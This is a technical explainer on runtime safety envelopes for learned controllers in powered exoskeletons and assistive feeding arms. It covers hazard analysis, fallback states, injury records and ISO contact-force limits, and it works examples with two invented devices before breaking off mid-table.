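# Runtime safety envelopes for learned controllers in wearable and assistive robots

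## What a safety envelope is and which robots need one

Wearable and assistive robots move, support or handle a person's body. They include powered exoskeletons, powered prostheses, and robotic arms that feed or dress people who cannot do it alone. More and more of them run on a learned controller, or policy, whose mapping from sensor readings to commands was fitted to data or learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most policies are neural networks, and it is usually infeasible to prove in advance how a large neural network will behave in every situation. A safety envelope, which consists of limits, monitors, filters and fallback controllers, addresses this problem by bounding what the robot can do, whatever its main controller commands.

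### Machines that touch people by design

A powered exoskeleton is a rigid frame worn alongside the limbs, with motors at the joints. Some models help healthy people to walk, run or lift, and others serve people with partial or complete paralysis. One of the latter, the ReWalk P6.0, is approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and is the device modelled in *Comparison of the dynamics of exoskeletal-assisted and unassisted locomotion*. Rigid frames are often heavy, and a frame that is misaligned with the body can cause pain or injury. *Comparison of Empirical and Reinforcement Learning (RL)-Based Control* gives these problems as the reason engineers turned to exosuits, which pull on the body through soft fabric, cables or air-filled actuators. A powered prosthesis replaces the limb, so the person's weight rests on the machine at every step. Assistive robots that are not worn include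 arms that feed, dress or bathe a person, and robots that lift a person from bed to chair.

Safety practice for factory robots developed around keeping people away from them. A fence or a light curtain keeps people out, and any contact is a fault. An assistive robot has to touch its user to do its job, and the contact may last all day. The person and the robot also move each other, and *An identification method of human joint interaction torque* describes the wearer and the exoskeleton as a single closed loop.

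The person's condition also matters. A factory worker can usually pull a hand away from a robot, but someone who needs a robot to eat may be unable to turn away from the spoon, and no wearer can step back from an exoskeleton. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not feel the pain that would warn them a strap is chafing their leg.

This section uses two invented devices as examples. Device A is a powered knee exoskeleton for a 75 kg wearer who cannot stand unaided. It can apply up to 40 newton metres (N m) of torque at the knee, and the lower leg and device together have an inertia of 0.5 kg m² about that joint. Its policy issues commands at 100 Hz, and a faster torque loop carries them out at 1,000 Hz. Device B is a feeding arm with an effective moving mass of 5 kg, which is the mass a person would feel if the arm struck them. Its policy issues commands at only 10 Hz. At an arm speed of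 0.25 metres per second, the spoon travels 25 mm between commands, which is a large distance inside a mouth.

### Torque, stiffness and impedance

Torque, or twisting effort, is a force multiplied by its distance from the joint. A 10 kg weight hanging 40 cm out from a hinge exerts about 40 N m, the torque that Device A can produce. If nothing else pushes or holds the leg, 40 N m accelerates it at 40 / 0.5 = 80 radians per second squared. After one policy period of 10 milliseconds, the leg has turned by about a quarter of a degree. After 100 milliseconds, it has turned by 23 degrees and is moving at 8 radians (about 460 degrees) per second. A single wrong command therefore moves the leg very little, but ten in a row can turn the joint through a good part of its range.

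Stiffness is push-back that grows with displacement, as in a spring. Damping is push-back that grows with speed, as in the closer on a heavy door. Inertia resists changes of speed, as a loaded shopping trolley does. Together they make up a robot's impedance, meaning how strongly it resists being moved from its intended motion. Many exoskeletons compute their torque from the first two:

torque = K × (intended angle − actual angle) + B × (intended speed − actual speed)

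where K is the stiffness and B the damping. With K at 100 N m per radian, a knee that sits still 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from where the controller wants it feels 20 N m. A leg swinging forward calls for low impedance, so that it gives way if the foot catches on a step. A leg that carries the body's weight calls for high impedance, because giving way there means a fall. The safe setting depends on what the wearer is doing, which is exactly the thing a controller can get wrong.

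### From hand-tuned profiles to learned policies

*Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (Park, Song and Kang, 2026) describes the three levels traditionally used in exoskeleton control. The high level estimates what the wearer is doing and intends to do. The middle level turns that estimate into a torque profile by setting its timing, size and shape, and the low level makes the motor follow the profile. Engineers tuned the middle level by hand or with human-in-the-loop optimisation, in which the device varies its assistance while instruments measure the wearer's response, often their energy use. This works for steady walking, but daily life contains little of it. The median walking bout is four steps long, and engineers can't write a separate mode for every shuffle, side-step and half-turn.

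*Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024) describes a hip and knee exoskeleton that replaces modes with one continuous quantity, the biological joint moment, which is the torque the wearer's body produces about a joint. Measuring it requires a laboratory with motion capture and force plates. The researchers measured it in 15 healthy people performing 28 activities, and trained a neural network on 19 of the activities to estimate the moments from wearable sensors alone. The exoskeleton then supplied 20% of the estimated hip moment and 15% of the estimated knee moment.

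The estimates explained on average 83% of the variation in the true moments for ten people whose data was not used in training. Compared with wearing the device unpowered, assistance reduced metabolic energy use in all four activities where the team measured it, by between 8.0% (lifting a weight) and 19.7% (walking uphill). Accuracy dropped on movements very different from those in the training set, such as burpees. In the worst of eight new tasks, the estimates explained only 24% of the variation at the hip.

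Molinaro and colleagues warned that a black-box network could produce a large, erroneous moment. They checked roughly ten million estimates and found that large errors were uncommon. Errors averaged −2.7% at the hip (standard deviation 7.8%) and −1.3% at the knee (standard deviation 6.6%). This is good evidence about typical errors but much weaker evidence about rare ones. Device A's policy would issue ten million commands in about 28 hours of use, so an error that occurs once in ten million commands would reach its wearer every few days.

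A second approach needs much less human data. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) put a simulated hip exoskeleton on a simulated body with 208 muscles. They trained three networks together, one to imitate recorded human motion, one to coordinate the muscles, and one to control the exoskeleton, with a reward for reducing muscle activation. The only human data was ten seconds of motion capture for each of three activities, and training took eight hours on one graphics card. They then tested the controller on a real device with eight able-bodied people and reported that, compared with wearing no exoskeleton, it reduced metabolic energy use by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in stair climbing.

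Collins, De Groote and colleagues dispute this in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*. The ten critics include Aaron Young, who also co-wrote the Molinaro study. They argue that the reported savings exceed physiological limits on how mechanical power relates to the energy muscles use, and that outsiders cannot verify the algorithm because Luo and colleagues published pseudocode but no executable code. The dispute is mostly about benefit, but it also matters for safety, because other researchers cannot study how a policy fails if they cannot run it.

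### Learned exoskeletons in 2026

Simulation training is now an active field, but its results in humans remain small. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, trained policies for the hip, knee and ankle and tested the hip policy on three healthy men. The men's metabolic rate fell by 6.9% ± 6.4% compared with wearing the same device at zero torque. The team also trained policies for simulated patients, with the excitation of certain muscles cut to 5% of normal, but those gains have been shown only in simulation. Park and colleagues tested five people to see whether the torque profile learned in simulation carried over to hardware. It carried over well for uphill walking (a correlation of 0.98) and less well for downhill walking (0.66).

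*UniExo* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for walking, turning, running and walking backward, with no switching between modes. Six people used it on a treadmill, and one of them also used it on a route that combined all four skills. The researchers did not measure metabolic cost. Similar work is under way on impaired gait. *Exo-plore* (2026) searches in simulation for the assistance that suits different severities of impairment, and *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* confines the policy's actions to a "safe corridor".

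Nearly all the hardware evidence for these policies thus comes from people who can walk or run without the machine, at modest torques. The exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues is limited to 15 N m, as UniExo was in its experiments, and the other three hip devices reach 18 N m. Device A applies more than twice as much torque to someone who depends on it to stay upright. The published results give little evidence of what happens to that wearer when the policy is wrong.

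Exoskeletons are already sold to consumers. Tom's Guide's *This AI-powered exoskeleton supports your entire lower body* reported in September 2026 on the Hypershell Halo, which folds into a backpack and was due to launch in November at $2,299. Hypershell had already sold more than 20,000 exoskeletons, according to Tinman Lab's blog post *when the robot learns your body*, which also mentions German Bionic's Exia, a lifting aid trained on billions of motion data points. The label "AI-powered" is little help in judging how much of an envelope a device needs. It can cover a classifier that picks one of several fixed assistance modes as well as a network that sets the torque directly, and the network needs far more of an envelope than the classifier.

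Patrick Slade of Harvard, another of the ten critics, says in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that he expects people to be able to buy self-personalising devices within the next several years. Researchers in the field say safety still needs work. A roadmap for task-agnostic control, published by Young and his co-authors in August 2026, identifies safety as a challenge alongside optimisation, sensing and training data, according to Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Research Explores Future of AI-Powered Exoskeletons*.

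### From policy to motor in Device A

A policy never touches the wearer directly. Its command passes through several layers first, and each layer offers a place to enforce something.

| Layer of Device A | What it does | What an envelope can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure joint angle, speed, torque and load on the foot | Reject impossible readings, or readings that contradict each other |
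| Policy, 100 Hz | Turns recent readings into a torque command | Watch its inputs and outputs from outside |
| Command stage | Scales and smooths the command | Cap the torque, limit how fast it changes, substitute a fallback command |
| Torque loop, 1,000 Hz | Corrects the motor ten times for each policy command | Enforce limits on measured torque and speed; notice when commands stop arriving |
| Motor drive | Switches current through the motor windings | Cap the current; cut the power through a separate circuit |
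| Joint | Transmits torque to the leg | Stop the motion mechanically at the end of its range |

The research devices already contain parts of a safety envelope. UniExo clips its torque at 15 N m and smooths it with a 6 Hz low-pass filter, which removes fast changes. Park and colleagues limit how much the command can change in one step, then filter it. These measures mainly serve comfort and smoothness, and turning them into safety functions requires some care about where they are placed.

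Choi and colleagues, for example, multiply the filtered command by 1.5 to make up for torque lost between the motor and the hip. This is sensible, but if Device A applied a 40 N m cap before the same gain, the command could reach 60 N m, so the cap should come after the last multiplication.

Filters cause a different problem because they slow good commands as much as bad ones. Park and colleagues use a filter with a time constant of 0.15 seconds on their hardware. Suppose Device A had that filter, and a monitor upstream of it replaced a wrong 40 N m command with zero. Device A would still apply about 15 N m to the knee 150 milliseconds later, so an emergency command has to enter downstream of the filter.

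The protection a cap provides depends on which torque it limits and where it runs. The exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues sends its motors open-loop torque commands, so the cap limits the requested torque, and the torque at the knee may differ. Device A measures torque and can limit the actual torque as long as the sensor works. A cap that runs on the same computer as the policy stops working when that computer hangs. The torque loop and the motor drive are better places for the final limits because they can keep running, or shut down in an orderly way, after the policy stops sending commands.

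### Runtime assurance

The general method behind safety envelopes is runtime assurance, which leaves the complex controller unverified and verifies a small mechanism around it. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the main controller produces a desired input, and the assurance mechanism uses that input and the system's current state to choose the actual input. The actual input must keep the system safe and, within that limit, stay as close as possible to the desired one. Some mechanisms switch to a fallback controller, as in the Simplex designs, and others adjust each command slightly, often with a control barrier function.

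A state is safe, in the sense used here, only if the system can go on obeying the rules from that state for all future time. Hobbs and colleagues call these states the safe set and separate them from the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

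Device A has the same problem as the car. Suppose the knee is 10 degrees short of full extension and straightening at 6 radians per second. Braking with the full 40 N m slows the leg at 80 radians per second squared, so it needs 6² / (2 × 80) = 0.225 radians, or about 13 degrees, to stop. The joint therefore reaches full extension still turning at nearly 3 radians per second, even though no angle limit was broken when the braking began. A monitor that checks only the angle trips too late, but it can trip in time if it also checks the speed. That check is a line of arithmetic that an engineer can verify in full.

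This verification is useful for learned control because it does not get harder as the policy grows. The mechanism treats the policy as a source of arbitrary commands, so it works the same way for a three-layer network, a very large one, or an exoskeleton control program written by a language model. In principle, engineers need not repeat the proof when the policy changes. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some confidence, not replace that confidence.

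The best-known precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, when the system had been on the jets for less than two years, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only the aircraft's state, the height of the ground and a manoeuvre that worked, and had no model of why the pilot was diving.

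Recovery is harder for assistive robots. For a fighter, levelling the wings and climbing is the right recovery in nearly every case. Device A has no equivalent. Cutting the power may be right when the wearer is sitting, but it drops a wearer who is halfway out of a chair. Device A also has only tenths of a second to recover, while the F-16 had several seconds. And the aircraft's designers know its behaviour well, while half of Device A's mechanics is a human leg that may tire, stiffen or go into spasm.

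### What an envelope promises

A safety envelope guarantees a bound under stated assumptions. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe a guarantee as specifying a class of failure and the conditions under which it will not happen. This is their response to the common complaint that safety guarantees aim at "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard. One of their examples of a failure to exclude is a prosthesis that forces a joint past its range of motion. For Device A, the guarantee might be that the knee will not pass full extension, provided that the angle sensor is accurate to one degree, the motor delivers its braking torque within five milliseconds, and the wearer's own muscles add no more than 10 N m in the wrong direction. A violent spasm breaks the third condition, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The conditions deserve as much scrutiny as the proof,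 since the proof is worth very little if they don't match the actual leg.

A safety envelope does not guarantee good assistance. A robot that never moves gives no assistance, yet it satisfies many safety constraints, as Hsu and colleagues point out. A robot that moves within its limits can also be unhelpful. Slade notes that a motorized device can make movement harder when it works out of step with the wearer, and a 15 N m cap still allows a torque of 12 N m at the wrong moment in the stride. In a mild example from Molinaro and colleagues, participants walking on level ground used more energy with the powered exoskeleton than without any exoskeleton, probably because of its weight, although the 15 N m cap was in force the whole time.

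## Listing the hazards and choosing a safe state

Engineers start work on an envelope by listing failures, because they have to specify which failure a guarantee excludes. For each one, they need to know what could cause it, what injury could follow, and which measurable quantity the envelope would have to bound. If there is no such quantity, the hazard needs a different remedy, such as padding, medical screening or training.

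### From hazard to bounded quantity

*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* (Massardi, Pinto-Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation exposes someone to it, and a hazardous event leads to the harm itself. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In Device A, the motor's 40 N m of torque is a hazard, and strapping a leg into the frame creates a hazardous situation. If a false sensor reading then makes the knee straighten too fast, that is a hazardous event, and the harm might be a torn ligament.

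ISO 14971 describes risk management for medical devices in general. IEC 80601-2-78, which covers rehabilitation robots, adds hazards that a generic list could miss, including misaligned joints, unintended movement when the patient and the robot share control, and movement beyond the limits set for an individual patient.

Brainstorming with clinicians, users and engineers gives a first list of hazards. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is more systematic. The analyst takes each command and asks what happens if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, if Device A's policy omits the command to straighten the knee during stance, the wearer sinks. If the policy gives the command while the wearer is sitting down, it pushes them backward. If the command comes late, the knee has already buckled,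 and if it lasts too long, it drives the joint to the end of its range. A learned policy can make all of these mistakes while every component is working, so an analyst who lists only component failures would miss them.

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) started from an STPA of this kind in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*. They then checked its results by having an occupational therapist dress seven healthy people, who held their arms in postures common after a stroke.

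Massardi and colleagues left falls off their list of hazardous events because a fall is usually the consequence of something earlier, such as an unexpected motion or shutdown. Designing an envelope requires the whole sequence of events, since the envelope has to act on an early one.

### Hazards of a worn device

Falls matter most to users. Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilization of Exoskeletons through Active Ankle Compensation*, cite a survey in which wheelchair users and health professionals ranked minimising the risk of falling as the most important design consideration. For an exoskeleton that moves both hips and knees, one quantity to bound is a balance point, which Vianello, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2023), in *Exoskeleton-Mediated Physical Human-Human Interaction for a Sit-to-Stand Rehabilitation Task*, keep within a region supported by the feet:

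balance point = position of the centre of mass + its speed × √(h / g)

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. With h at 1 metre, the square root is 0.32 seconds, so a body moving forward at 0.3 metres per second counts as 10 cm further forward than it is. Device A acts only at the knee and can't steer this point. It can stop the knee from giving way, so it has to bound the knee's angle and bending speed while the foot carries weight.

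Mechanical stops keep a joint within the machine's range, which may be wider than the wearer's. Many people with paralysis have contractures, permanent losses of movement caused by shortened muscles or tendons. The trials listed in *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) exclude people whose knee contracture exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 5 to 20 degrees across the trials. A participant just under the threshold can still reach the end of their own range well before the machine reaches its stop. Device A therefore needs a limit measured on the wearer, and that limit has to combine angle with speed, for the reason shown in the braking example.

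Torque against the wearer's intended motion is harder to limit because no sensor measures intention directly. Some exoskeletons start a step when the user shifts their weight, and He and colleagues note that an accidental shift can trigger one. They also list a 2013 report in which a ReWalk's left hip stayed at 90 degrees while its right hip tried to extend as the user stood up. A rough substitute is to limit how much torque may oppose the joint's measured motion, and for how long. This limit has to depend on the load on the foot, because torque should oppose the motion when a knee is buckling.

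Spasticity is an involuntary tightening of muscle that increases with the speed of the stretch. Chavarrías, Rodriguez-Cianca and Lanillos (2025), in *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a knee whose reflex sets in at around 1 radian per second in mild cases and 0.25 radians per second in the most severe cases they modelled. These thresholds are model settings, not clinical limits, but they show the scale of the problem. Device A's full torque brings an unresisted leg to 1 radian per second in 12.5 milliseconds and to 0.25 radians per second in about 3 milliseconds. A policy that runs every 10 milliseconds cannot enforce the lower limit, so the 1,000 Hz torque loop must enforce it. Torque also needs a limit, because a controller that rigidly follows its planned trajectory will push harder as the muscle stiffens.

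*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) explains that misalignment is partly built in, because the axis of a human knee shifts as it bends, while most exoskeleton knees are simple hinges, so the two drift apart during every step. A badly placed cuff makes the offset worse. The straps then drag on the skin and load the joint in directions that a torque sensor at the motor cannot detect. The envelope should therefore bound pressure and shear at the cuff, which requires sensors in the cuff. Without them, the envelope cannot cover this hazard, and fitting, padding and skin checks have to control it.

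Osteoporosis is common after spinal cord injury, and weakened bone may fracture under ordinary loads. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes a participant who broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, although an experienced physiotherapist had done the screening. *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* reports a broken heel in a participant who had no feeling in the legs, so the researchers could not establish when the break happened or which of two devices was involved. A torque cap reduces this hazard but does not remove it, because standing up loads the bones even when the motor works correctly.

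### Hazards of feeding and dressing

Most of Device B's hazards occur at the mouth. The spoon can strike a tooth or press into the palate, and the person may bite on it as the arm withdraws. An envelope can address these hazards by limiting the arm's speed near the face, the contact force, and how far the spoon goes past the lips.

Choking needs different limits, because food can block an airway while the forces on the spoon are too small for a force monitor to detect anything unusual. The safety envelope should limit the size of each mouthful and the pace of feeding, so that the robot offers the next spoonful only when the person has swallowed and is ready.

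Clothing can pull on a limb some distance from the robot's gripper. Rafiq and colleagues treat pulling forces up to 15 N as normal, 15 to 35 N as a possible snag, and anything higher as hazardous. They based these thresholds on what healthy volunteers found comfortable, so limits for frail users need more evidence.

### The record of real injuries

Skin and soft-tissue damage is the most frequent injury in the exoskeleton literature that He and colleagues reviewed. In one ReWalk study, 5 of 10 participants had skin damage, and two of them left because it kept recurring. Falls appear less often, largely because trials use harnesses and attendants. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes three participants whom an overhead tether caught when they fell. Two of them fell a total of three times because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and the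 third fell more than ten times because of malfunctioning crutches.

Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information about adverse effects, so adverse effects may have occurred in the other 51 without being reported.

The best comparison comes from a randomised trial, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024), which assigned 78 veterans to a wheelchair plus a ReWalk exoskeleton and 83 to a wheelchair alone. Serious adverse events of any kind affected 12 people (15.4%) in the exoskeleton group and 14 (16.9%) in the wheelchair-only group. Of the study's 11 fractures, nine resulted from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities without the exoskeleton. The other two were heel fractures discovered when participants first stood and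 stepped in the device. They had probably existed beforehand, and no more device-related fractures occurred after the team added foot X-rays to the screening.

This is reassuring about screened users, but the exposure was small. Participants used the device at home for about 86 minutes a week over an average of 7.7 weeks, or roughly 11 hours each. Even if all 78 had done so, they would have totaled only about 860 hours. Zero device-related fractures in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one in about 290 hours. At that upper limit, someone using the device 86 minutes a week would have one fracture about every four years. The trial also excluded people with very low bone density, which was the most common reason for failing screening.

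Results from smaller clinical studies are consistent with this. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* counted 17 adverse events in 100 sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) found one device-related event, a case of low blood pressure with fatigue and dizziness, among 33 patients over 546 sessions. Wandercraft, which makes the Atalante, sponsored that study, and the sessions took place in rehabilitation centres. Both results provide little evidence about the safety of someone using an exoskeleton alone at home.

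Outside trials, the main US source is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its *TPLC* database, which follows devices over their whole life cycle, shows 17 adverse-event reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, including six in 2024 and six in 2025. Six reports are coded for bone fracture, two for limb fracture and one for hip fracture. A report can have several codes, so between six and nine involved a broken bone. Seven reports identify no device or use problem, and four are coded as having insufficient information.

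These counts cannot be converted into rates, because the reports do not include how many people used the devices or for how long. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file reports, while clinicians and patients may choose to. The agency warns that reports may be incomplete, unverified or biased, and that they cannot be used alone to determine how common an event is. Under-reporting is especially likely here, because a wearer without sensation may not notice an injury. No problem code identifies a learned controller, so the rise to six reports a year is not evidence for or against learned control.

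In April 2025, Wandercraft warned that its Atalante X exoskeleton might lose its sideways balance and make the patient fall (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X*, 2025). FDA lists the cause as use error. The company told operators to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout each session, so safety depends partly on the operator's grip.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

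An emergency stop on a factory robot usually ends by removing power from the motors. On Device A, the same action removes the support that keeps the wearer upright. If support vanishes in stance and the body falls freely, a drop of 10 cm takes

t = √(2 × 0.10 / 9.81) ≈ 0.14 seconds

Free fall is a cautious assumption for someone standing still, because a nearly straight leg carries weight through its bones and buckles slowly at first. It is less cautious for someone already moving down. Starting at 0.3 metres per second, they would fall the same distance in about 0.12 seconds.

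Sensing the failure, deciding to act and switching to the fallback must all fit within this time and leave some distance to stop the body. If support returns after 50 milliseconds, the body has dropped 1.2 cm, and stopping it before the total drop exceeds 10 cm takes an average force of 1.14 times body weight. After 100 milliseconds, it has dropped 4.9 cm, and stopping it takes almost twice body weight.

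Torque is an even tighter constraint. Suppose the thigh and lower leg are each 40 cm long and one leg carries all 75 kg. Device A's 40 N m motor can hold the knee only up to a bend of about 16 degrees, when the hip has dropped less than 1 cm. After a 10 cm drop, the knee has bent 58 degrees and holding it takes about 140 N m. Crutches, the other leg or a companion may share the load, but the motor alone cannot stop a full collapse. Device A therefore needs a mechanical brake that is stronger than its motor and engages when the power fails.

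The same problem arises when a robot lifts an object or moves a patient. *Identifying Facilitators, Barriers, and Potential Solutions of Adopting Exoskeletons and Exosuits* gives the example of a construction worker whose exoskeleton fails while holding up an overhead load that is too heavy for the worker alone.

### Choosing between responses

Commercial exoskeletons respond differently to power failure. ReWalk sinks slowly, because the wearer's weight has to turn the motors as the joints fold. Indego and Ekso lock the knees and free the hips. He et al. point out that a ReWalk user probably has no chair behind them when the device sinks, and that a knee that locks during the swing phase, with the foot in the air, creates a new risk.

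| Response | Effect | Where it suits | Where it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | The motor neither helps nor resists | Sitting | Standing, or halfway out of a chair |
| Damping | Resists fast motion but cannot hold a position | A leg in swing; a spasm while seated | Standing, because the knee slowly sinks |
| Locking | Fixes the joint | Standing with the knee nearly straight | A leg in swing; sitting down |
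| Controlled lowering | Lets the body or load descend at a limited speed | Sitting down with a seat in place; ending a patient lift | Anywhere without a clear surface below |
| Holding still | Keeps the current position | A patient in mid-lift, briefly; a spoon outside the mouth | A spoon in the mouth; a snagged sleeve |
| Retracting | Moves the arm away along a checked path | Feeding, once the mouth is open | A bite on the spoon; a snagged sleeve |

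Stepping needs two responses in quick succession. While the leg swings, light damping lets the foot come down. Once the foot takes weight, the knee has to lock. The choice of safe state depends on the foot sensor, and a wrong reading would trigger the wrong response, so the reading also needs checking.

Dressing has no single safe state either. When the force exceeds 35 N, Rafiq and colleagues' robot pauses and asks the user through a chatbot whether to free the garment by hand, let the robot try, or abort. If the user chooses to free it, the arm becomes compliant. This works for someone with a usable hand and enough time to answer. Device B's users may have neither, so its arm should yield to light pressure without waiting for a reply.

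### When holding still traps a person

Locking and holding can also injure the user. He et al. report that 4 of 22 stroke patients in a study of HAL, a Japanese exoskeleton, had a sharp drop in blood pressure on sitting or standing up. Someone who faints in a locked exoskeleton stays upright when they need to lie down. A spasm against a fixed joint is also dangerous. A user of the Rex exoskeleton who had osteoporosis fractured both legs in one reported case. The manufacturer thought a spasm had pushed the ankles and knees out of line, and that braces restricting the ankles may have contributed.

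Fire is another reason a wearer may need to get out of the device quickly, and two of the 17 FDA reports are coded for it. A locked joint therefore needs a release that works without power and that a companion can find and operate. The release should lower the wearer slowly, since just freeing the knee brings back the fall that the lock was meant to prevent. On a feeding or dressing arm, the release should let a person push the arm away without it dropping under its own weight.

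The entries below combine these choices for the two invented devices. Where the safe state depends on posture, the monitor has to determine the posture before it can act.

| Device and hazard | Quantity to bound | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| A: knee gives way in stance | Bend angle and speed under load; time to takeover | Knee locked by the brake, then slow lowering to a seat |
| A: knee passes the wearer's range | Angle and speed together | Stopped short of the limit; locked if loaded, damped if not |
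| A: torque against intended motion | Opposing torque and its duration | Zero torque if seated, damping in swing, locked knee in stance |
| A: spasm | Joint speed and torque | Damping if seated; slow lowering with help if standing |
| A: misaligned cuff or skin damage | Pressure and shear at the cuff | Seated, power off, straps open |
| A: fracture in weak bone | Load on the foot and joint torque, after bone screening | Seated, with no weight on the leg |
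| B: spoon strikes or presses the mouth | Speed near the face, contact force, depth past the lips | Arm yields, then retracts slowly |
| B: bite on the spoon during withdrawal | Pulling force on the spoon | Arm yields until the mouth opens, then retracts |
| B: choking | Size of mouthful; time since the last swallow | Arm clear of the face, caregiver alerted |
| B: power fails near the face | Distance the arm sags | Arm supported against gravity but easy to push away |

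## Setting force, pressure and torque limits

Each quantity in the hazard list needs a numerical limit before an envelope can enforce it. The most detailed contact limits come from industrial robotics, where insurers and standards committees have tried to establish how hard a robot may touch a worker. These limits are a starting point for Device B, whose spoon touches the user briefly, but they are much less useful for Device A, whose cuffs press on the leg the whole time it is worn.

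### Where the contact limits come from

Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so some contact is unavoidable. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) set out to define how much is tolerable. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its research institute first searched the literature for injury data. Researchers at the University of Mainz then pressed a small, angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until the pressure became painful.

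ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots published in 2016, adopted the resulting limits. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the same values. Each body region has a maximum force and a maximum pressure for quasi-static contact, in which the body part is clamped. For most regions, the limits are twice as high for transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. The force limit for a hand is 140 N when clamped and 280 N when free to recoil. A robot has to stay within both the force and pressure limits. Pressure is usually the limiting factor for edges and corners. Force matters more for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue while the pressure on the skin stays low.

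The evidence behind these values is uneven. The pressure limits come from the Mainz study, the force limits from a review of 180 publications, and the doubling for transient contact from two older studies. The pressure limits are set at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below them. A designer who wants painless contact has to stay well under these limits.

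In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe most of the ISO limits as preliminary and report tests on 112 healthy people to replace them. A hand-cranked press squeezed each body part until the participant stopped the press, and a pendulum struck each part slightly faster each time until the participant reported pain. Sleep masks and headphones kept people from bracing themselves. The Mainz thresholds were, on average, nearly three times those the team found when it repeated the Mainz procedure with the same shape of plunger. Only 11 people took part in that comparison, but a separate study of 90 men agrees better with the lower values. None of the tests caused an injury, and earlier research puts the onset of bruising or swelling at about three times the force that causes pain. Slightly exceeding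 a pain limit will therefore probably hurt a healthy adult but not injure them.

The standards are changing slowly. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, repeats the 2016 limits unchanged in its Annex M (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). A revision of the 2016 document began in June 2025 as ISO/AWI 15066-1. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists the revision's subject as "biomechanical thresholds and data" and the 2016 document as its predecessor. An engineer who copies a limit into an envelope today should record its source, since the limit may change during the device's life.

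### The permitted speed of a collision

A robot must limit the force of an impact by limiting its speed beforehand, because the force peaks before most controllers can react. In the usual model, the robot is a mass m_robot moving at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_body, and a spring of stiffness k between them represents soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed in three steps.

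When the tissue is most compressed, both masses move together. Conservation of momentum gives their common speed as m_robot × v / (m_robot + m_body). The motion has lost some kinetic energy by then, and the amount is

½ × μ × v², where 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot

The compressed tissue stores that energy, and a spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(μk)

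The result does not depend on how the body part rebounds, because the greatest force occurs before any rebound.

For a hand, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. Device B has an effective mass of 5 kg, so the reduced mass μ is 0.54 kg. With the transient limit of 280 N, the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second, which is faster than most feeding arms would need to move.

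The permitted speed drops if the hand is trapped between the arm and a table. ISO's method changes only the force limit, from 280 N to 140 N, which halves the speed to 0.70 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues object that a trapped hand cannot recoil, so its effective mass is practically infinite and μ becomes the robot's full 5 kg. The permitted speed is then 0.23 metres per second. Their objection follows from the model, and the lower figure is the one to use wherever the hand could be trapped.

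| What Device B strikes | Force limit | Body mass in the formula | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
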